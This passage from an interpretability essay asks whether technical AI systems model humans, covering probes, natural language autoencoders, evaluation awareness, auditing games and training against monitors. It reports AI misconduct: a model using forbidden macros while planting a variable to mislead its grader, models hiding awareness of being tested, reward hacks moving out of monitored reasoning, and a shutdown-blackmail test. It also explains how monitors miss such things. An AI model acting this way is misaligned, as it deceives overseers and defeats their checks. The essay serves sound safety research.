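where z is the list of activations, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used two controls. One was to train the same probe on the raw description of the board, which shows what the network's own computation adds. The other was to train it to predict random numbers, which shows whether a probe this flexible could fit anything at all.

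The probes recovered many of the concepts more accurately from the activations than from the raw board. McGrath and colleagues also followed the network through training. At first, counting the pieces explained most of its evaluation of a position, and king safety and mobility became important only later. They note that their probes establish correlation, not causation.

AlphaZero therefore contains many human concepts, but there is no known reason to think it contains a model of humans. King safety, for example, is a fact about the board. People noticed it because it helps them win, and AlphaZero presumably learned it for the same reason. An inspector who finds familiar human ideas inside a technical system has not found information about humans. AlphaZero also knows a lot that is unfamiliar to people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features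 that human games lack. The researchers worked with four top grandmasters to see whether people could learn new concepts drawn from its activations.

McGrath and colleagues probed for properties of positions, not of players, so they did not directly test whether AlphaZero models humans. A skill probe trained on AlphaZero's activations for positions from human games would probably beat guessing, because strong and weak players reach different positions. Even a probe on Karvonen's untrained network reached 69.3% accuracy. Beating guessing would therefore show only that the positions contain clues to skill. To show more, the probe would have to beat one trained on the raw board, and steering along the skill direction would have to change how AlphaZero plays.

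### Maia-2 and knowledge that does not show in behaviour

Unlike AlphaZero, the Maia project's Maia-2 network predicts which move a human player of a given rating will make, including mistakes. The user enters the rating as one of 11 levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so the network doesn't need to estimate it. Its model of humans is much more detailed than a single number, since it covers what a player at each level will miss in each position. Someone could combine it with an ordinary chess engine to look for moves that are objectively poor but that a player rated 1200 will answer badly.

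When Maia-2 imitates a weak player, it might represent the position less accurately, or it might represent it just as accurately and still play a bad move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested this on more than a million positions where the network blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. They kept the positions and weights fixed and changed only the rating.

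The first probes were trained to detect 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. They were right about 96% of the time at every rating. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between ratings, and a probe trained at one rating also worked at the others. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because every concept follows from the board, and the board was the same at every rating. A probe might therefore be computing part of the answer itself rather than finding it in the model.

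Jiao and colleagues found stronger evidence by retraining only Maia-2's final layer, which turns activations into moves and holds 8.2% of the weights. For each of 71 concepts, they trained a new final layer to pick the move that Maia-2 already chooses at its highest rating. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The activations feeding the final layer had not changed, so they must already have contained the information needed to find the better moves.

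Follow-up tests don't fit two other explanations, that the new layer learned to play good chess in general or that it learned to patch the low-rated activations it had trained on. A layer trained for one concept did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts, at all but the lowest ratings. A layer trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0% at the lowest. Jiao and colleagues also amplified internal features associated with a concept, without retraining, which raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, but only to 16.3% when they amplified random features.

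Behaviour can therefore understate what a network contains. In Maia-2 the hidden knowledge is about chess, but other networks could contain hidden knowledge about people. If a technical system never adapts its output to its users, it may have no information about them, or it may have information that its last layers do not use. The change that brought out Maia-2's knowledge was small and linear, so a little further training on a new task could have a similar effect. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models work this way, and their concepts cover only the board position at one moment, not plans several moves deep.

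### User models in language models that do technical work

The language models people now use for programming and research are an extreme case of training on human records. They learned from an enormous amount of text by all kinds of people, whose age, education and purpose all affect what they write next. Developers then trained the models further to help whoever is asking. A *user model* is what a language model has inferred about the person it is talking to.

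A user model can be useful for technical help. A commenter on the forum post *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated* argued that a coding assistant should estimate its user's programming skill, so that it can defer to an expert but keep to its answer with a novice. Karvonen found much the same kind of estimate in his chess networks. Another commenter complained about having to impress the assistant with vocabulary.

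Coding tools often make it easy for a model to infer who its user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, note that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, puts the user's account e-mail address into the text the model reads. They simulated 280 users and gave Claude tasks in which the user's identity should not matter, such as grading an answer or estimating its chance of solving a hard problem. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher rather than an ordinary member of the public, Claude's estimates of its chance were on average 1.5 percentage points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. These average effects are small, but some individuals had much larger ones. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by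 5 points. Of 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence with her than with an ordinary user, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Claude's written reasoning mentioned recognising the user in fewer than 1% of trials.

These changes in behaviour don't establish what happens inside the model. Probes might, but a probe's accuracy is weak evidence if a classifier can score about as well from the text alone. Garg rechecked published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with an accuracy of 94% to 98%. A classifier that saw only short sequences of characters and words from the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so any competent reader could identify it from the text. The probe scores therefore leave open whether Llama-2-Chat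 has a user model.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by measuring how activations and answers change together. They wrote pairs of conversations that were identical except that one contained hints of the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or of playground games. Both ended with a request for five films. For each pair, they measured how far the hints had moved the activations:

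s = ‖A(with hints) − A(without hints)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

They averaged s over the layers that carried the effect and compared it with how much the recommendations had changed. The highest correlation, across 50 pairs, was 0.87. Hints that a user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models they tested, but hints that a user was white changed none, and the correlation for those hints was also weak. When a conversation hinted at two attributes, the internal change was roughly the sum of the changes each hint caused alone, but the recommendations shifted 28% to 38% less than the sum of their separate shifts.

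Yan and colleagues then removed the direction associated with a hint while the model wrote its answer. This often suppressed the effect, at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes made the stereotyping worse. Whether they could remove one attribute without affecting another depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

### Reading and rewriting a user model

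The most direct attempt to extract a user model is a method from Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. Its target is what the model believes about the user, whether or not the belief is true. It covers 13 attributes, including education, income, emotional state and whether the user means harm, and works like this:

1. Show a language model a real conversation, and ask multiple-choice questions about the user. Record the probabilities it gives to each answer.
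2. Run a copy of the model on the conversation alone, and record its activations h at the last word.
3. Compress h to 128 numbers, v = Ah, where A is a table of weights to be learned.
4. Give a second copy the questions without the conversation, and add Bv to its activations, where B is another learned table.
5. Adjust A and B until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the model that saw the conversation.

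The language model's weights never change. The second copy gets information about the conversation only through v, so v has to contain whatever part of that information the answers depend on.

Probes could read the 13 attributes from these 128 numbers almost as well as from the full activations, which have 32 times as many numbers. To change an attribute the model had inferred, such as gender, Holmov and colleagues averaged v over users the model classified as male and over users it classified as female, and added the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the model's answer to the chosen value 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering with the full activations and 13% for a random direction of the same size. The method also did better than ordinary steering on two other models, by 13 and 23 percentage points, although random directions flipped 27% of answers on one of them.

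Rewriting a belief also changed the model's film recommendations and the main character of a story, and changing the user's apparent intent altered how often the model refused a request. But when Holmov and colleagues changed one attribute on Llama, answers about the other twelve also flipped 37% of the time on average. Some of these attributes may be closely linked inside the model, or the method may fail to separate them.

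Probes trained on conversations that state a person's attribute outright scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar conversations, but only 0.43 on what Llama had inferred from natural conversations. An inspector who trained a probe on explicit examples could therefore get excellent test results and still miss most of what the model infers in practice.

It is unclear whether v contains beliefs or only clues, such as "mentions homework", from which the second copy works out an answer when asked. The changes in recommendations and refusals are evidence against clues alone, since they occurred when nobody was asking about the user. Whatever their form, these user models can change during a conversation rather than being fixed in the weights. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that when a new person took over a conversation partway through, the model's internal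 estimate of the user's age group usually caught up within one or two turns, and at once if someone announced the change. An inspector who examined such a model only on mathematics problems might find no representation of a particular user, even though the model could form one within a message or two.

### Which kinds of data make a human model likely

The equation for Karvonen's networks suggests a rough test for other systems, which is to ask whether knowing something about the people who produced the data would reduce the network's error. That depends mostly on what the network has to predict.

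Systems trained on records of human choices nearly always form models of people. Games, computer code, scientific papers and written proofs are all such records, so a network that learns to predict what comes next is predicting what a person chose. How much it learns about people depends on its size and on how varied those people are. Chess shows that a technical subject does not prevent a network from modeling people.

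**Formal problems.** Knowing about people doesn't help a system when a computer generates the problems and a program checks the answers. It can help when people choose the problems, as with the composed chess problem in the previous section. It can help much more if the system first learns from proofs that people wrote, since these are human records.

Representing humans does not help a network trained in a simulator of physics or a board game, but representing other agents may. A poker program that learned from self-play would have to estimate what its opponent holds and is likely to believe, even though the opponent was a copy of itself, and some of that skill might carry over to people. A traffic simulator with simulated pedestrians would teach a network its programmers' assumptions about pedestrians.

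**Measurements of nature.** A network like MatterGen would gain little from modelling people, but people still chose its training data. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (2025) shows that such choices can leave strong traces. Given only a molecule's structure, a simple classifier predicted which of 1,815 authors had made it, with accuracy far above chance. Some chemists had very recognisable styles, though others were almost impossible to identify. The chest X-rays discussed in the previous section also contained unexpected information about patients.

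Such traces can be useful to a network even when its task is purely chemical. If a laboratory has spent years improving drugs against one protein, most of its later molecules will probably bind to that protein, so a network could predict binding by recognising the laboratory's style. It would then be using a fact about what certain chemists were trying to do. This is an even more limited model of people than an estimate of their skill, and it would be of little help in deceiving anyone, but a developer who had trained the network only on molecules would not expect to find it.

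## Can a system be caught thinking about people while it works?

An inspector can examine what a network contains or watch what it computes during a task. Any language model trained on ordinary text contains a great deal of information about people, so it would fail the first check, but it might still prove a theorem without using that information. Garrabrant's rule and Hubinger's sandbox condition both concern what the system is thinking about, so the second check suits them better. It would also rule out far fewer capable systems, though someone would have to run it for as long as the system works.

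Probes can detect some reasoning about people while a system works, but only for properties that a researcher has thought of beforehand. Nobody can list every way a system that designs alloys might model or reason about people. A tool that describes whatever an activation encodes, without needing a property specified in advance, would work better.

### Turning activations into English

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released such a tool in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works. Hubinger, who proposed STEM AI, is a co-author.

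A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, and both start as copies of the *target*, the model under inspection. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run a passage through the target, whose weights stay fixed. Record the activations h at one token (a word or piece of a word) in one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
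2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt at a point where a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes an explanation z, which is four or five short snippets of English.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which outputs its own version of the activations, AR(z).
4. Measure the error, ‖h − AR(z)‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error. Reward the verbalizer for explanations that lead to small errors, so that it writes more like them.

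The team reports the quality of the reconstruction as

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

FVE (fraction of variance explained) is 0 for a reconstructor that learns nothing from the text and 1 for a perfect one. Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor receives only the text, so anything it recovers about a particular activation must come from the words. But an explanation can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the explanations turned into gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on another Claude model's summaries of the passages. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary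 meaning of the words.

The researchers tested whether the explanations describe something the target model uses. Claude Opus 4.6, the target, had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the target's activations. The target switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

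In one of their cases, the team found a model of the user that nobody was looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations showed that it had represented the user as a native speaker of that language long before it replied, and in one conversation before any plausible clue had appeared. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An inspector would probably not have had a probe ready for that representation.

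*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test of whether the tool can find knowledge that a model can't or won't state. One task was to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. With almost every phrasing of the question, the language model Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from explanations of its own activations than from the text. So the activations contained facts about the writers that the model did not reliably give when asked.

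### Signs of a test in coding work

The most relevant results for technical systems concern evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the explanations suggested that Claude had recognised a test:

| Setting | Share with signs of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding problems | 26% |
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding | 16% |
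| Real use of claude.ai, from users who had opted in | under 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, Claude never mentioned any suspicion in its written output.

Awareness of a test is outside-world cognition because the assigned problem does not call for it. The correct fix for a bug in a web framework is the same whether the bug comes from a customer or a benchmark. A system that represents which of these it came from is representing its own situation and would fail Hubinger's condition, though it would not necessarily model the testers. One explanation that was counted as evaluation-aware described the text as consistent with "swebench task format", which may mean only that the model recognised a familiar style of problem.

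In a training transcript, another model, Claude Mythos Preview, came closer to modeling a human. It was told to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands), but it used one anyway and put the variable "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script. The explanations described reasoning about a presumed grader, with the variable as a way to mislead it. The grader may well have been a program, but to deceive a person, a system would also need to predict what they will notice. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's output.

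For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew 50 random tokens from Claude's responses and had a language model grade the explanation for each token. They counted the whole transcript if at least one explanation received a positive grade. If each explanation independently had a 0.6% chance of a positive grade, this rule would produce a rate of 26%. The team calls the rule arbitrary and doesn't interpret 26% as the probability Claude assigns to being in a test.

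Comparisons between settings are more trustworthy. The measure rose when the researchers steered Claude's activations towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered the other way. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. The grader flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of internal programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The team took that 4% as a rough noise level and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Claude never stated any suspicion.

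The measure also missed cases. In one test, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down, and it had a chance to blackmail him. The suspicion that this was a test appeared more often in Claude's written reasoning than in the explanations. The random sample of tokens usually skipped the few sentences where the suspicion appeared, and even the explanations of neighbouring tokens did not include it.

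### Looking for a hidden motive

Anthropic also tried the tool in an *auditing game*, in which researchers give a model a secret motive and an auditor tries to discover it. The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers in training. The researchers then taught it to exploit 47 of the biases and hide this. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because, according to the fictional study, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain it.

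The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to find the common cause, which was that the target knew about these biases and was exploiting them. Without access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found explanations describing the chocolate as a known reward-model bias.

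This motive is fairly close to the one that worries Kumar and Garrabrant, because the target chose its answers by predicting what a judge would reward. The tool made the auditor at least four times as likely to find the motive. But the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time, even though the motive affected dozens of behaviours. Supervisors could not rely on the tool alone to catch a system that occasionally considered its reviewers.

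The result also depended on which layer the tool read. The successful version read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. A version trained on activations from two thirds of the way through the network picked up individual biases but not the idea that connected them. Anthropic used that depth for its main evaluations of the tool, so an inspector without the earlier research might easily have chosen the wrong layer.

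### Awareness that models rarely state

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), who are outside Anthropic, used probes to look for evaluation awareness in six models with publicly available weights. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At its best layer, every probe separated benchmark questions from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a language model used as a judge found no written sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

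The probe was also a poor predictor of which answers would mention a test, and its correlation with the judge's scores stayed below 0.19. But when Heidari and colleagues steered four of the models along the probe's direction, the judge's average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction therefore affects what these models write about being tested, at least when the steering is strong.

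An AUROC of 0.7 is modest. Benchmark questions also look different from ordinary chat, so a probe could tell them apart by style even if the model had not recognised a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, avoided this problem by training Qwen3.5-27B to mark its answer with the sign § whenever it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning.

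They then tried to predict the sign from the activations that came before it. They used ten probes, language models trained to answer questions about activations, and a method that translates activations into likely words. None predicted it reliably, although the model was responding to fairly obvious cues. They had fitted all these methods to the original Qwen model, so some of the failure may come from how the extra training changed the model. They did not test natural language autoencoders.

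What a model says is also an unreliable guide to what it noticed while working. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned them unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The follow-up question may prompt a model to notice clues it had missed, so the 45.5% figure does not measure what Opus 4.6 recognised while it was working.

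Some models write much more often that they might be in a test. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports an OpenAI study in which six models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. More text doesn't always help a monitor. In a British security simulation that Exame also describes, one OpenAI model missed 19% of another's violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning.

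Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested may have side effects. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being tested. Holding 5,000 of them at their ordinary level reduced the share of answers containing such statements from between 12.6% and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. In the model examined most closely, it also lowered a probe's score for unstated awareness. But that model then refused fewer harmful requests, even in answers that had never mentioned a test. Outside-world cognition may therefore share mechanisms with behaviour that developers want to keep, such as refusing harmful requests.

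### How far to trust the explanations

Explanations from natural language autoencoders can contain made-up details. Some explanations of the rabbit couplet included a quoted phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text, and one for a passage on Korean history included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They could test this only on claims about the text, because nobody has an independent record of the model's thoughts.

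Broad themes might be enough for Garrabrant's rule, which depends only on what a thought is about. But the verbalizer is a language model with extensive knowledge of people, and it may infer more than the activation contains. If an explanation of a proof step mentions "a student", that idea could come from the target or the verbalizer. A rule that halts the system at any thought about people would then produce many false alarms.

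Two papers question whether the explanations describe activations at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a text can single out one activation without describing what that activation means, as a fingerprint singles out a person. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar tool, whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

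A related worry is that the verbalizer merely reconstructs the target's input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides good evidence that it does more than this. Researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model to conceal different words, then gave them identical text. The explanations differed depending on the secret word, so they must have drawn on something besides the text. But they included the secret word at only 14% to 27% of positions, even though each model had just one word to hide.

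Such misses are more serious because the verbalizer takes a lot of computation to run. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so inspectors have to sample. Suppose a thought about a supervisor lasts for 20 tokens of a 5,000-token answer. A random sample of 50 tokens has about an 18% chance of including any of them, and even then the verbalizer may not mention the thought.

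Developers may at least be able to reuse the tool on modified models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that it worked on lightly retrained copies of a model without retraining the tool itself, although its quality dropped noticeably for the largest model. They also used it to describe how the original model's activations differed from those of copies that each had a secret word, and this revealed most of the words. A developer could use the same comparison to check whether a round of training had introduced thoughts about people.

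A more basic obstacle for truly narrow systems is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and has to write English, which a copy of MatterGen cannot do. An outside language model might be trained to interpret MatterGen's activations, but it would start out unfamiliar with them, and any mention of people in its explanations could easily come from the language model rather than from MatterGen. The method is best suited to systems that already contain a lot of knowledge about humans.

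### Training against the check

Once a check exists, developers may be tempted to reward the system for passing it. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses why this can backfire when the monitor is imperfect. In a simple version of the argument, modelling the grader earns the system an extra reward g, the monitor notices with probability q, and each detection costs a penalty c. The behaviour pays on average when

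g > qc

Training can respond to a penalty by removing the behaviour or by reducing q, the chance of detection. A heavier penalty increases the pressure towards both. The system doesn't need to plan to evade detection, because training reinforces whatever variations score better, including those that the monitor can't read.

In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning a good score without properly doing the task) to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of hacking, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

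If those signs count hacks accurately, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, since 1.26 × 36.4 is about four times 11.2. Anyone judging the run by the model's reasoning would have concluded that it was improving. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and not part of any production model, but the result fits earlier evidence. OpenAI researchers had warned in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that optimising a model's written reasoning can quickly teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi treats this as a reason never to train that way.

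*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* separates rewards for the final output from rewards for the reasoning text. Training is likely to break the chain of thought when the two conflict, as they apparently did in Google's run, where taking shortcuts still earned reward but mentioning them did not. A narrow system could face the same conflict if modelling its graders improved its scores while a monitor penalised any visible thought about them.

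Google's result concerns written reasoning, which a model can change without changing the calculation behind it. Evading a check on activations might be harder, because the calculation itself would have to change form. But many other forms could evade a linear probe. In the X-ray networks, a nonlinear classifier could still detect a patient's sex after researchers had removed the linear trace of it. Natural language autoencoders need so much compute that running them on every token during training is impractical, which offers some accidental protection against models learning to evade them.

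Google's policy, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. A developer who follows such a policy can still discard a system that fails a check and start again, which is the "mulligan" Olah had in mind. Suppose that half of all fresh training runs produce a system that thinks about its supervisors, and that the check misses a fifth of those and never raises a false alarm. One in six of the systems that pass will think about their supervisors, however many the developer discards first. If 99% of runs produce such a system, the share of passing systems that do so rises to about 95%. Repeatedly retraining one system until it passes is worse, because the miss rate can rise with each attempt.

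## Can interpretability show that a human model is absent?

Observing a system at work can show, at best, that no one detected it reasoning about humans. It cannot show that the system has no human model, because a network may contain information that it did not use during the observation. Proving absence requires an inspector to rule out every form that information could take, while a single probe that finds a model of the user is enough to disprove it.

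### Why absence is harder to show than presence

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. The study looked at *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. In one task, a model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands somebody a drink. The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. The experimenter replaces the outputs of a few heads with their outputs from a sentence whose answer is a different name. If the model switches to that name more than 90% of the time, those heads are enough to carry the answer.

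Certifying that some small set of heads is enough requires only one such set, and took between 32 and 45,000 interventions, depending mostly on the margin by which the set cleared the threshold. To certify that no single head is enough, the experimenter has to test every head, which took about 1,000 interventions. Ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, because the models had between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs. The same models have roughly 6 to 32 million groups of three heads.

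He et al. certified all 118 of the negative claims they tested, so absence can be certified when the candidates form a finite list. There is no such list for a human model, which could sit in a group of heads, in one direction among a layer's activations, or in a pattern spread over several layers. In five models, 120 to 200 test prompts were enough to certify that removing one particular direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests. An inspector who knew where to look might need as few prompts to show that a system uses a human model. But a single layer has infinitely many directions, so testing them one at a time can't show that none of them carries a human model.

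Their theory also explains when no amount of testing will do. Let θ be the network under test, and let θ′ be any network for which the claim is false. An experiment *a* produces its possible results with probabilities P(θ,a) for the first network and P(θ′,a) for the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much evidence one run provides, on average, for telling the two apart. If the inspector divides the runs among the experiments in proportions wₐ, the evidence per run against the most similar false case is at best

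D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL( P(θ,a) ‖ P(θ′,a) )

An inspector who accepts an error rate of α then needs at least ln(1/α)/D* runs on average. For α = 5%, the numerator is about 3, so D* = 0.001 means at least 3,000 runs. If D* is zero, no number of runs is enough.

D* is zero whenever some network with a human model would give the same results in every available experiment. He and colleagues built two tiny networks whose outputs matched exactly at a chosen delay, but only one had feedback among its units. Tests of the output could never distinguish them, while recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Partial access to the internal units can also be insufficient. With one of four units unrecorded, a measure of how the units depend on each other stayed almost entirely undetermined, however much data the researchers collected.

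A human model is hard to rule out in a narrow system if it becomes active only on unusual inputs, such as a message that mentions an audit. If the system solves crystal problems, an inspector who records its activations on ordinary ones won't detect the human model, even after a million problems. The weights must contain it, but an inspector can find it there only if they can interpret the weights.

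The same work implies that a claim of absence needs a threshold, such as "no component changes more than 1% of outputs", because samples cannot establish that an effect is exactly zero. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true effect and the threshold, so an effect ten times closer to the threshold takes about a hundred times as many runs. The work also implies that a certificate covers only the network tested, so a developer who retrains a system has to inspect it again. Copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that differed only in their random starting weights were about equally accurate, but some needed two attention heads for the same task and others needed three.

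### Probing for a list of human attributes

The simplest audit is to list facts about people, train a probe for each, and report that a human model is absent if no probe beats its controls. Its obvious weakness is that it can miss any fact not on the list. The 13 user attributes that Holmov and colleagues tested include education and emotional state, which make sense for a chatbot. For a system that designs alloys, the dangerous fact might be that reviewers rarely question a smooth-looking plot, and training a probe for that would require labelled examples of careless reviewing.

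Even for a listed attribute, a probe may fail only because it cannot read the encoding. Mahran (2026) states this limit precisely in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Let φ(s) be the network's internal representation of a situation s, and let p be the probe. Suppose s₁ and s₂ differ only in whether a supervisor will check the answer.

- If p(φ(s₁)) ≠ p(φ(s₂)), then φ(s₁) ≠ φ(s₂), so the network distinguishes the two situations.
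- If p(φ(s₁)) = p(φ(s₂)), the network may treat them alike, or the probe may have given the same reading for two different representations.

A probe can therefore show that information is absent only if it preserves everything in the representation it reads. Ordinary probes reduce thousands of activations to one score and discard nearly all the information in them. For example, a linear probe would have found no sign of a patient's sex in the X-ray networks from which researchers had removed its linear trace, even if a nonlinear trace remained.

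An inspector could avoid this loss by comparing the full activations directly. But almost any change in the input changes some activation, even in a network with no concept of a supervisor. The test would therefore detect mere dependence on the input, which makes it too strict to be useful. If a crystal generator receives only a target property, an inspector can tell without a probe that it has no information about who typed the request. Its weights could still hold general information about people, so this shows only that it has no model of the particular user.

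Longer lists of attributes and stronger probes help the audit find more, but finding nothing is still not evidence about attributes that nobody tested.

### Listing every feature

Olah, the interpretability researcher who called such checks a mulligan, has proposed a more ambitious method called *enumerative safety*, in which an inspector lists every feature a network can represent and confirms that none is dangerous. For a narrow system, the inspector would confirm that no feature is about people, without having to guess in advance what the human model looks like.

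Reading off the neurons one by one won't produce this list, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the activations and letting the directions overlap slightly. The main tool for separating them is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network trained on the activations of the first. It takes the activations x of one layer, a list of d numbers, and computes

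z = σ( E(x − b) + c )

x̂ = Dz + b

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and z is a list of feature strengths at least several times longer than x. The function σ sets nearly all of z to zero. In one common version, it keeps only the 64 largest entries. Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Each column of D is a direction in the activations, and researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one meaningful feature.

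An audit for human models would go like this:

1. Run the network on a large, varied set of inputs and record the activations of each layer.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on each layer.
3. For every feature, collect the inputs that activate it most strongly, and have a language model describe what they have in common.
4. Examine every feature whose description involves people.
5. If there are none, claim that the network has no human model.

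By mid-2024, researchers had extracted features in this way from models with billions of weights, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). This method has found many interesting features, but step 5 is a problem because it assumes that the list of features is complete.

### What the list leaves out

Researchers usually report an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus the FVE score used for natural language autoencoders. This figure can greatly understate how much the autoencoder misses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available language model. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance, but about 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, produced by a few enormous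 activations that help the model direct its attention and carry little information about the text. Outside that direction, the autoencoders left 33% of the variance unexplained.

If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, and the autoencoder reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

FVU outside the direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

For Qwen, dividing by 1 − w multiplies the reported error by about 890. In the models Delisle and Tan tested this way, the share left unexplained outside the dominant direction was 12% to 33%. They also trained autoencoders on activations with that direction removed, which cut the remaining error by a third for Qwen but by less than 5% for the other models.

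That leaves plenty of room for a human model. Karvonen changed a chess network's estimate of player skill by steering along a single direction in its 512-dimensional activation space. If variance were spread evenly, one such direction would account for about 0.2% of it. In practice the spread is uneven, and a feature that strongly affects the output will often account for more than that, but it may not.

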